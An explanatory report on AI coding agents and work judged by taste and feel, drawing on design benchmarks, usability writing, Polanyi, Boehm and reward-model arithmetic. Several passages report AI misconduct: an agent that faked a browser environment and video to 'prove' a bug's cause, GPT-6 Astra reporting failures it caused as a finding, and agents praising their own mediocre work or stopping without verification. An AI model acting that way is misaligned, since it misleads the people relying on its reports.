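# AI agents on work judged by taste and feel, and why people stay in the loop

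## What it means for work to be judged by taste and feel

An AI agent is an AI model that works in steps with tools (editing files, running code, using a browser) until it judges a task finished. By late 2026 agents can build whole applications from a short request, and programs can test a good deal of what they build, but not every quality. Taste is the ability to tell better from worse when no written rule settles the matter. Feel is how a product seems in use, which covers its timing, motion and responsiveness, and whether the next step is obvious. Most of the evidence on how agents handle taste and feel comes from user interfaces, with some from games, music and research work.

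Suppose a shop that sells tea asks an agent for a checkout page. The agent writes the page and tests that the total equals the goods plus delivery, that an expired card fails, and that a paid order reaches the database exactly once. Every test passes, and the agent reports that the page is finished. Then the owner tries to buy a tin of tea. At the last step, the total above the card number box disappears. The Pay button does nothing visible for about a second, so the owner presses it again. The page also looks like many other shops' pages, with white cards on a purple gradient.

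### Three kinds of fault

The missing total is a functional bug. The code calculates the right sum, but the page doesn't show it. A program can test for this by loading the last step and failing if the figure is absent. The agent's tests passed because they covered the arithmetic but not the display. Any engineer could add the missing check in a minute, but somebody has to think of it, and people tend to do so just after they have seen the total missing.

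The late button is a usability problem because the function works but people still stumble over it. A test can time the gap between the press and the first change on the screen, but someone must first decide how long is too long. A rubric, a list of criteria for scoring work, can cover more with a line such as "every press gets an immediate visible response". Choosing the right criterion for this button is harder. Au (2026), who had measured user experience for a decade, writes in *You can't hill climb your way to "good experience"* that there is hardly any usability metric for which higher is always better. Sometimes a designer wants friction. A short pause before money leaves an account may be welcome, but the same pause on a "next" button is a nuisance.

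Au's complaint about agents is mostly about faults of this sort: walls of text in opaque terms, steps in no clear order, controls where nobody would look for them. Getting a usable interface out of a model took Au about three times the effort of getting the functions to work, and the result was still painful to use. (Au calls the piece a rant, and it rests on one person's projects.)

The template look is an aesthetic weakness. A page can work, be easy to navigate and pass every test, and still be dull. A rubric can catch some of this. An engineer at Anthropic who spent months on the problem wrote one with criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Pages made from unmodified stock components fail on originality, as do pages with telltale signs of AI work such as purple gradients over white cards, so the tea shop's page would fail. But such a rubric works best on clichés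 that someone has already noticed. The engineer grants that aesthetics can't be fully reduced to a score, and taste is hard to write down in advance. There may be no way to tell whether customers will trust the shop with a card number except to see how they react to the page.

Real applications mix function, usability and aesthetics. The Anthropic engineer gave a single agent a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games, and the result looked right when first opened. But fixed-height panels left most of the window empty. Users had to create characters and objects before filling a level, but nothing on the screen showed them that order. In the finished game, the characters did not respond to the controls because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. The unresponsive characters are a functional fault, and the hidden order of steps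 is a usability problem. The wasted space could count as a problem of usability or aesthetics.

The boundaries also depend on the specification, the written statement of what the work must do, which includes the user's prompt. If the tea shop's owner had asked for a response within a tenth of a second, the late button would have been a failed requirement, and fixing it would have been a checkable task, meaning one whose success a program can test. So whether work is judged by taste and feel depends partly on the work itself and partly on how much someone has managed to write down about it.

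All these are faults in what Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, calls external quality, meaning what users and other stakeholders experience. Morris says internal quality, such as tidy code, matters when it affects external quality, for instance by letting agents change the software faster.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent pairs a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and checks. The person states an outcome, and the model chooses a step, perhaps to read some files and draft a plan. The harness checks that the step is allowed, runs it, and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop lets the agent edit files, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. It may also open the page in a browser and take screenshots. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course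 slides, describes the cycle as repeating until the model stops calling tools and answers the user, which in practice means that it treats the task as done. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as able to create a website and check that all the site's features work.

That decision to stop can greatly affect an agent's score. The UT Austin slides describe an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, tested an agent on 89 command-line tasks. LangChain kept the model fixed and changed the harness, and the score rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. With the stock harness, the agent often wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run the verification before finishing. This rule only helps when there is a check to run. A check could catch the tea shop's missing total,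 but no command can test for its generic template look.

Writers use the word "agent" loosely, so complaints about agents can be about different things. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) uses it for products such as Claude Code and Codex, which this report calls harnesses, and argues that they have stayed poor while the models inside them improved. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka defines the agent as the loop that repeatedly calls the model and the harness as the scaffold that manages that loop.

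The agent's cycle of edits and tests is one example of a feedback loop, in which someone or something makes work, judges it and revises it. The judge can be a program such as a test, a person, or an AI judge, which is a model that scores work or chooses the better of two pieces. An unattended run is a stretch of agent work during which no person looks at the result or steers it. The UT Austin slides recommend that a person check before the edits begin (is this the right change?) and again before acceptance (did the change do it?). They warn that people skip the later check because they liked the plan. The tea shop's owner could have approved a good plan and still needed someone to press the button to find out that it responds late.

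### What agents could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability (half the time, for the 50% horizon). *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, puts the longest measured horizon in January 2026 at about five hours of software work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are roughly consistent, since five hours doubling at that pace for ten months comes to about 34 hours.

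Agents do less well on work that people delegate as part of their ordinary jobs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If the work-week figure is a 50% horizon, the agents succeeded about as often on these delegated tasks as on METR tasks ten to twenty times longer. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and different people decide what counts as success, but OpenAI acknowledges a gap of this kind.

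Taste cannot explain all of that gap. Udinmwen also reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Much of that code is presumably testable.

Other evidence does point to judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that kind of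 task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own account of the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Three claims about agents and people

People who work with agents often treat three claims as one: that agents fail to notice faults of taste and feel, that AI judges cannot fully replace people, and that human attention therefore limits how many agents can run. All three are about present systems, and any of them may be wrong or stop being true.

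When agents fail to notice a fault, they neither report it nor repair it unless someone points it out. Au offers one reason to expect such failures in interfaces. An agent completing a task on a website usually does better than a typical person, because it reads all the text and instructions on the page and people mostly don't. The agent may have no trouble with a page that a customer couldn't use, so its success is poor evidence that the page is usable.

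The Anthropic engineer describes a different failing, in which agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person finds it obviously mediocre. This is most pronounced in design. The tea shop would get the same page whether the agent missed a fault or excused it, but the two problems need different fixes. A stricter judge, separate from the agent that builds, might help with leniency, and engineers have built loops of making and judging for that reason. It would do little about a delay that no judge perceives. The LangChain experiment also makes it hard to dismiss a simpler possibility, that agents miss some of these faults only because nothing in the harness makes them check.

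The claim that AI judges cannot fully replace people still allows them to replace people in part. An AI judge could agree with most people about most pages and still be wrong about the unusual ones, where a second opinion is most useful. People also disagree with one another about design, so the fair standard for an AI judge is how well one person's verdict predicts another's, not perfect agreement. In a small piece of evidence from outside design, METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also limited by what they can perceive. When the Anthropic engineer had agents build a music program, the model checking it could not hear, which weakened its feedback on musical quality. A model that takes in sound might remove that obstacle, just as a video could show a button's delay that a still screenshot can't.

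If both claims hold, people have to look at the work, and their time becomes scarce. Morris says agents produce code faster than people can inspect it, so anyone who insists on reading every line becomes the bottleneck. But even if both claims are true, the conclusion drawn from them can be false. Morris would rather have people "on the loop", where someone who dislikes a result changes the harness that produced it instead of fixing the result by hand, so that the correction applies to every later run. How far that works for taste depends on how much of their reaction people can put into instructions and checks.

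In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu goes further and reports that a testing-heavy workflow with no human review produced much higher quality than any review-based workflow Luu had seen. Luu is still wary of agents. One of them, told to prove which change had caused an interface bug, built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug and produced a convincing video of it. Luu's preferred methods include fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing is a good way to find broken functions, but it doesn't detect problems of taste such as the tea shop's purple gradient.

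Money may also run out before attention does. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day, and at that price many organisations would stop adding agents while their staff still had time to spare.

Even with better models, people would still have some reasons to stay involved. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Morris separates the loop that builds the software from the loop that decides what it is for, and expects people to keep running the second because they are the ones who want what it produces. An agent with excellent taste would still have to find out what kind of shop the owner wanted.

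## Theoretical arguments: why a specification leaves quality out

A longer specification would help the tea shop's owner. Au reports that much of the pain goes away when a person works out the screens, steps and layout before handing the job to a model. But Au also finds that the model makes the wrong choice wherever the instructions leave room for one. Even a patient owner probably couldn't close every gap in advance, partly because of limits on what people can put into words and when, and partly because of how developers train models.

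### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers but can't explain how. He called such knowledge tacit. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, the term also covers the hunches and informed guesses of people exploring a problem.

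An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), applies the idea to skill. In a passage that *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) quotes, Polanyi says that skilled people follow rules "which are not known as such to the person following them". In one of the book's examples, a cyclist stays up at a given angle of lean by steering along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and telling it to a beginner would not prevent a fall. Polanyi concludes that the rules of an art are maxims, which can guide someone who already has the practical knowledge but cannot replace it.

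A specification for the tea shop might contain the maxim "the checkout should feel calm and trustworthy". A designer who has made fifty checkout pages could apply it, but an agent without that practical knowledge could follow it superficially, by adding a beige background and a picture of a padlock.

In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa (2026) writes as an artist who judges work in progress by the joy it brings. Moussa often can't put the reasons into words, even privately, and expects that having to justify every step would get in the way of making anything. Working with an agent means starting with a hunch about the result and then giving instructions to reach it. Moussa's own process doesn't follow that order, although some ways of working with agents have still been effective.

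The best reply to Polanyi is that people can often show what they can't state. Polanyi himself discussed an example. Police had begun giving witnesses a large collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features, and a witness who could not describe a face could put together a fair likeness from them. Polanyi answered that the witness still could not say how they matched a remembered nose to a pictured one. That is true, but it matters little to someone who only needs the likeness.

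Machine learning gets around the problem in the same way. In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating work whose rules nobody can state. He pointed out that a program may infer such rules from examples. Language models learned to write fluent English without anyone giving them a complete set of rules. For design, the equivalent of the police pictures is the pairwise preference, a judgement that one of two pieces of work is better. *Taste Is Not a Moat* describes an office version in which an expert reacts to a draft and works out why, and the system then applies that reason to the next hundred drafts.

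So Polanyi's point is a strong argument against getting quality from written instructions alone, but a much weaker one against getting it from examples. Someone still has to look at actual work to supply those examples.

### Standards that people find by looking

Polanyi's expert can't put what he knows into words, but the software engineer Barry Boehm was concerned with people who may not yet have a preference to describe. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, Boehm (2000) recalls a time when requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming. That order works only if the requirements can be known before anyone builds the system. In *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems*, Boehm (2000) says this is generally untrue of new interactive software. Users asked what screen layout they need will usually answer, "I can't tell you,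 but I'll know it when I see it", which Boehm shortens to IKIWISI.

Boehm's main example is about speed. In the early 1980s a large government organisation hired the contractor TRW to build a query system for more than 1,000 users. The two parties wrote a response time of under one second into the contract, based largely on surveys of what users needed. After 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that only a highly customised design, with more than 25 computers storing copies of data, could meet that limit. The estimated cost had risen to nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype and found that a four-second response satisfied users 90% of the time. Relaxing the requirement cut development costs to about $30 million.

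The surveys had produced a precise, testable standard that was wrong. The tea shop's slow Pay button shows the opposite error, since the owner found a second without any response too long. People may have to experience a wait to know whether it is too long.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in people grading a language model's output. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. EvalGen suggests criteria, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on 100 outputs from a prompt that extracted named entities, such as people and brands, from tweets.

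The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them discover those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them admitted to marking outputs bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks, so the recorded grades did not always reflect the grader's opinion.

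Participants also meant different things by the same words. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted a brand mentioned as "#Nike" left out of the output entirely, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant. A participant who had been wondering about hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

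This is why nobody can give all their feedback in advance. If a person notices that they care about something only when they see the tenth output, they can't include it in instructions written before the first. Writing the instructions more carefully doesn't solve this, because the output that would prompt the thought doesn't exist yet. The study's task, extracting names from tweets, was also fairly dry. People's standards for a checkout page are probably no more settled, though the study did not test that.

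Software engineers' standard answer is to give people something to look at early. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a textbook chapter, opens with a buyer who can't describe the chemical-tracking system she needs but will know it when she sees it. Agents make this much easier. The tea shop's owner could ask for ten rough checkouts, spend an hour with them and then write a far better specification. One EvalGen participant wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria.

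Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would then stay fixed. They compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as common mistakes turn up, and they expect any change to the model or prompt to cause more drift. Their sessions were too short to settle this, because participants had little time to repeat the cycle.

Drift from adding a criterion for each new type of fault should eventually slow as the person runs short of new types, at least while the agent keeps producing similar work. Drift from loosening "all" to "most" may continue, because that change accommodates what the current model can do, and the person might well revise it for a better model. So early prototypes could move much of the feedback to the start of a project, but some would still have to wait for the finished work.

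### What a program can score

Polanyi and Boehm were writing about people. Training AI models by reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest where a program can supply the score. A test suite can score an enormous number of attempts at little expense and, unless the tests are faulty, gives the same result each time. A designer might manage a few dozen comparisons in an hour, and may later contradict some of them.

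Suppose a model writes the tea shop's checkout page eight times in training and earns 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Five attempts pass, so the average is 0.625. In one common method, each attempt's credit is its score minus the average, which is +0.375 for a pass and −0.625 for a fail. If only one of the five passing pages responds the instant someone presses Pay, it still earns +0.375, the same as the four that respond late. If all eight pages pass, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the batch, even if the pages look very different.

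This arithmetic rewards good design only when it happens to coincide with passing the tests, though it doesn't make a model worse at design. Au describes the same bias toward testable work in finished coding agents, which do best when a task has a definite pass or fail and they can retry after each failure until something passes.

In Au's experience, models give command-line tools too many options with long-winded names, group functions oddly and make people run several steps where fewer would do. Yet these tools have no layout or animation, and programs can test them easily. The faults are visible in plain text, so poor visual perception can't be the whole explanation. They look more like what would result if training rewarded tools for working and ignored what they were like to use, though one person's projects can't establish that cause.

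Developers can score more aspects of the work by adding timing tests and rubrics. They can also collect people's preferences, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as scores. Researchers have trained models on designers' feedback too. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* reports that in June 2026 Thais Castello Branco raised $18.5 million for Taste Labs, whose customers are AI companies. Castello Branco defines taste as "the bar of quality in the absence of correctness", which roughly describes what a test suite leaves out. Investors expect demand for better signals, but their investment is weak evidence that the signals work.

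With a substitute score, the agent may learn to score well with the reward model in ways that a person would not like. But the difficulty with training signals seems more likely to make taste lag behind checkable skills than to stop it from improving. METR's staff raised their rating of models' evaluation designs within a year, even though no simple test can grade those designs.

### One score for people who disagree

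Reward models raise a separate problem, which is whose preferences they predict. The usual way to turn choices between pairs into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Here rA and rB are the values of designs A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Each design's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the values. Equal values give each design a 50% chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives the design with the higher value about 90%. Developers collect many choices, find the values that make those choices most probable, and then train the model to produce work with a high value.

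Trouble can start when the raters want different things. Let design A be a dense, dark checkout, B an airy, pale one, and C a familiar arrangement of white cards. Half the raters value A, B and C at 2.2, 0 and 1.5. The other half value them at 0, 2.2 and 1.5. The formula gives these results for each half, and averaging them gives the pooled column:

| Comparison | First half | Second half | Pooled |
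|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| C beats A | 33.2% | 81.8% | 57.5% |
| C beats B | 81.8% | 33.2% | 57.5% |

C wins both of its pooled comparisons, although neither half ranks it first. A developer who fits one set of values to the pooled results will get 0 for A, 0 for B and about 0.3 for C. Those values reproduce the pooled column exactly, so the developer cannot tell from the fit that there are two camps. People who were all indifferent between A and B and slightly preferred C would produce the same numbers.

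Training then magnifies the slight preference. A model that simply maximises the score will produce C every time, rather than 57.5% of the time, because C has the highest value. Developers usually soften this effect by penalising a model for drifting far from its starting point. This is a plausible route to bland output, because a small preference for the design that nobody minds can lead the model to produce almost nothing else.

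C is still the best choice for a shop that can have only one checkout, because its average value across everyone is 1.5, against 1.1 for A or B. In this example, C wins the pooled vote if both halves value it above 1.1 and loses if both value it less. Choosing C gives people less value only when the shop could have given each half its own favourite, which is worth 2.2 to them.

Personalisation would do that by fitting separate values for each person or group. Stating a style can have much the same effect. If the owner asks for a dense, dark page and the raters judge how well each design meets that request, people who would privately choose the pale one can still agree that A fits best. The pooled model applies when nobody has said what they want, and a one-sentence prompt often comes close to that. The example also assumes a sharp, even split, and how far real designers disagree would need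 to be measured.

Pooling also can't explain all sameness. A model that learned from existing web pages would favour common layouts before any rater saw its work. And raters in the example like C well enough, whereas many people dislike the purple gradient. Perhaps raters find one such page pleasant, and people get sick of the style only after seeing hundreds. Pairwise choices between single pages would not measure that effect.

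Moussa blames generic output on a broader cause, the loss of culture and shared meaning, which leaves work that "optimises for the lowest common denominator". Moussa takes the idea from Steve Jobs, who said in a 1996 documentary that Microsoft had no taste and likened it to McDonald's. C fails by that standard, even though more people would accept it than any other option. Someone who thinks good taste means knowing what the public will buy could reasonably call C a success.

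### Whether taste will remain a human speciality

These difficulties may all be temporary. *Taste is a proxy for science* (2026) describes taste as what people have "yet to fully describe", and the word as one they use when they can't give a reason. Once somebody finds the reason, an agent can apply it. An agent may not even need a full explanation. Castello Branco calls taste a compressed judgement that people learn from exposure and from recognising patterns. If designers learn it that way, a model that has processed far more pages than any designer has seen might learn it too, without anyone stating the rules. Polanyi gives no reason to rule this out, since human apprentices also pick up skills that their teachers can't explain.

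In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) expects talk of taste to become outdated, as talk of "prompt engineering" did. Su recalls that two years earlier, journalists were calling prompt engineering the durable profession of the future. They had seen that engineers were writing more and more prompts and that good ones were hard to write, and they assumed this would continue. Prompts did become central to software, but models improved so much that people no longer needed special skill to get useful code from them.

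Su also thinks the word "taste" is too vague to support the hopes people place in it. Some use it for whatever AI can't do yet, so once AI can recognize a good interface, taste comes to mean knowing which apps people want. Others define it as a quality only humans can have, a claim no evidence could disprove. A third group means the ability to make products that the masses love. Su grants that this ability is real and that AI will make the few who have it more powerful. But Su says nearly everyone believes they have it, including all the product managers Su has worked with, and almost nobody does. On this view, AI only needs to match the ordinary professional, whose taste is probably no better than AI's.

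Su's complaint about moving goalposts is fair. If taste means whatever written rules don't settle, it shrinks each time someone writes a rule, and no one can ever refute the claim that AI lacks it. Claims about particular faults, such as a button that responds late or a confusing order of steps, are safer because people can test whether an agent catches them.

The parallel with prompt writing is weaker. Skill in phrasing a request became less important as models got better at inferring what people meant, but a model can't infer from a request for a checkout page whether the owner likes dark pages. The skill also still matters for interfaces if Au is right that people must draw up the screens and steps themselves.

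Au argues more broadly that nobody can reach a good experience by hill climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating until no small change helps. Au says a confusing interface can stay confusing through hundreds of rearrangements and then become clear once just a few changes are all present, even though each alone may do almost nothing.

Suppose another version of the tea shop's checkout asks for the card, then the delivery option, and then shows a summary page with the total. On its own, showing a total beside the card box would mislead people, because they haven't chosen delivery yet. Asking for delivery first would only swap two steps. Removing the summary would take away the only correct total. With all three changes, customers choose delivery, see the right total beside the card box and pay, and the checkout is one page shorter. An agent that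 tested the changes one at a time could easily reject them all. *Metrics Fetishism* criticizes game developers for a similar habit of collecting whatever data is convenient and then using it to try to improve the game step by step.

An agent doesn't have to work in small steps, though. It can make all three changes at once, or write a hundred complete checkouts from scratch, so finding a good design is less of an obstacle than knowing which of the hundred is best. Au's case is stronger on this point, where the doubts about usability metrics apply. A reward model that predicts people's overall preferences avoids choosing a single measure, but its predictions are only as good as the comparisons behind it, and raters who glance at two screenshots are judging the checkouts without trying to buy tea.

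Au adds that even expert designers can't fully predict what will work with users. That supports part of Su's case, because an AI then has a lower standard to meet to replace an expert's guess. It also means that a shop with an excellent designer, human or artificial, still has reason to watch a few customers use the page. If a model could predict what those customers would do about as accurately as a usability test, most of Au's objection would no longer apply, because an agent could then search through whole designs using a score worth optimizing.

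## Ratings by people: how agents' work scores and how far designers agree

No model yet predicts customers' reactions well enough to replace real customers, so researchers still ask people which designs they like, mostly through blind votes. A voter sees two designs for the same request, doesn't know who or what made them, and picks the better one. Public sites such as Design Arena and LMArena's WebDev Arena let any visitor choose between AI-built interfaces. For other tests, researchers recruit professional designers.

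### From votes to a ranking

Many such rankings use Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+10^(-(RA-RB)/400))

RA and RB are the ratings of A and B. A program fits the ratings to all the votes at once. It can therefore use results against shared opponents to rank two models that have rarely been compared directly, and it gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

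Only the difference between ratings counts, so adding 500 points to every model on a list would change none of the predictions, and a rating of 1,700 means nothing outside its own list. If a site ranks only models, the winner could get the same votes whether its pages meet a good studio's standards or are merely less bad than the others. To learn how the models compare with professionals, someone has to enter human work in the same contest or ask a judge whether the models' work is good enough to use.

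### Blind votes against human designers

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses 33 briefs from real clients of Contra, a marketplace for freelance creative work, and includes a human design for each brief as a comparison. A panel of 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes on 17 entries. The table shows some of the results, and its last column applies the Elo formula to the ratings.

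| Entry | Elo rating | Share of votes won | Predicted chance of beating the human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | 1931 | 90% | 75% |
| Human designers | 1739 | 74% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1638 | 66% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1434 | 39% | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1221 | 20% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1121 | 12% | 3% |

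The human designs and Fable 5.2 scored too closely to rank, and the 95% intervals for their shares of the vote overlap (71–78% and 69–76%). Seventeen entries make 136 possible pairings, so each pairing got about 32 votes if Contra Labs spread them evenly. That is enough to show that the human designs beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, but far too few to tell a 54% chance of winning from a 50% chance.

Gestalt is well ahead of everyone else. Contra Labs labels it "stealth" and doesn't identify its maker, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a single model, a model in an elaborate harness, or a system in which a person helps. If Gestalt works without human help, AI can already make designs that professionals prefer to other professionals' work, at least on briefs like these.

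The votes are weaker evidence about how a design feels to use, because a designer can prefer one shop's website without trying to buy anything from it. A design can also win and still need changes before the client could use it.

Models with high general ability don't always rank high in the design votes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close behind the two leaders. In the design votes, Gemini 4 Argon came sixteenth out of seventeen. Some models, including Opus 5.5, do well on both lists.

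Working designers don't seem to be handing over whole jobs. In *Designing UIs with GenAI*, Wang (2026) interviewed 17 interface designers about tools that turn a prompt into a prototype. The designers mainly used the tools to get ideas quickly. They liked the speed and inspiration but worried about the quality of the designs and about losing their own creativity. Interviews take months to analyse and publish, so some of these designers may have been describing older models.

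### Good designs that look alike

A voter who sees one pair of pages can't tell that a model has made nearly the same page for a hundred other shops. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition directly in *Design Creativity Bench*. They work at Kombai, the software company that runs the benchmark's leaderboard.

Fifteen models each made 160 designs from paired briefs. Each pair asked for the same kind of page for two different businesses, such as a dashboard for a clinic and one for another business. Rusia and colleagues used a program to score how much two designs differed, from 0 (the same) to 1 (entirely different). They trained it to respond to changes in structure and ignore changes in text, icons and spacing. To check the program, people labelled 100 pairs of designs as distinct or not. Given one distinct pair and one non-distinct pair, the program gave the distinct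 pair the higher difference score about 85% of the time.

Designs by different models for the same brief differed by 0.59 on average, while a human design and a model's differed by 0.76. When the business changed, a model's two designs differed by 0.58, compared with 0.90 for the human ones. Even a model's designs for two unrelated pages differed by 0.81 on average, less than the human designs for different businesses.

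The human designers adapted designs from public galleries, which helped them produce varied pages because they drew on many other people's ideas. But designers normally work this way, and an agent with a browser could try it too.

Rusia and colleagues also checked each design against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it showed the requested content and had the necessary controls. Models met between 93% and 99% of the criteria, and human designers met 98%. So the models mostly made what the briefs asked for, but they made it in similar ways.

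Voters don't seem to reward originality much. Grok 4.7 was the second most original model in this test, judged by how far its designs differed from other models' designs for the same brief, but it won only 23% of its votes at Contra Labs. Opus 5.5 was third from the bottom for originality and won 73%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different briefs, but it fits the suspicion that people can like a common style one page at a time, even if they would tire of seeing it everywhere.

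### Whether an employer would accept the work

Epoch AI asked whether it would accept a model's work if one of its own employees had produced it. According to Mantell and Stewart, its October round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as Epoch's staff do.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the rubric for each task listed what Epoch would expect from a person, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If a person had handed in any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

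A score of 65% doesn't mean that only a third of the work remains, because the models may have met the easier criteria. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

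Another task asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style. Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that it no longer communicated well, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Examples are supposed to help when people can't put a standard into words, but the model missed the restraint that these examples presumably shared. Although this is only one chart, Hong and colleagues say the models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding.

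Asking Fable 5.1 to review its own work might not have fixed the chart. If it judged the chart as generously as the Anthropic engineer's agents judged their own designs, it would have had little reason to start again. A person who sees the two charts side by side can spot the problem in seconds.

The models are improving by Epoch's standard, though. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

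Fable 5.2 almost tied with human designers in Contra Labs' comparisons but fell short in Epoch's November round, as did the other five models that Hong tested. The two evaluations used different tasks and judges. Most of Epoch's tasks have little to do with visual design. Contra Labs asked designers to choose between two answers to somebody else's brief, whereas Epoch's staff know what their charts are for and what their readers are used to, so they can fail work that an outsider would like. They were also judging possible replacements for themselves, which may have made them strict.

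The Remote Labor Index applies a similar test to freelance work, using 240 real projects in 23 fields. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%, according to a reader's comment under the October post by Hong and colleagues. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these figures don't show what agents can do now, but the reasons for failure may still apply. According to the comment, 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. A program could catch many of the bad files, but somebody had to look at the substandard work to see that it was poor.

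### How far designers agree

Epoch can set one standard because it is one employer, but a benchmark that combines votes from dozens of designers assumes that they agree to some extent. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) tested how much they do. They took 100 written descriptions of mobile screens and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate four versions of each, which gave six pairs per description, or 600 in all. Twenty designers judged every pair, choosing which screen was better and whether it was slightly or much better.

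Two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.248. The two figures are nearly equivalent, because with two options chosen about equally often, chance produces 50% agreement, and (0.624 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.248.

The designers agreed considerably more than they would have by chance, even though alpha was low. If they had split by the same margin on every pair, an alpha of 0.25 would correspond to about 15 choosing one screen and 5 the other. Only 106 of the 600 pairs, or 18%, split 10–10 or 11–9, compared with about half if all 20 designers had chosen at random.

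Agreement also depended on the type of screen:

| Screen type | How often two designers agreed |
|---|---|
| Forms | 72% |
| Lists, diallers and search | 66–68% |
| Terms pages, cameras, media players and logins | 54–57% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more about structured screens with a clear main action. That fits the results for forms but not for logins, which usually have two boxes and a button. Perhaps many of the login designs were so alike that the designers, who had no way to call a tie, chose almost at random. Their ratings support this explanation, since across the 20 types of screen, designers agreed more where they more often called one version "much better" (a correlation of 0.77).

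Low agreement can come from opposed tastes or from similar options, so the 62% figure depends on the screens as well as the designers. All the screens in a comparison came from the same description and from two strong models. Designers would surely agree more if half the screens were terrible.

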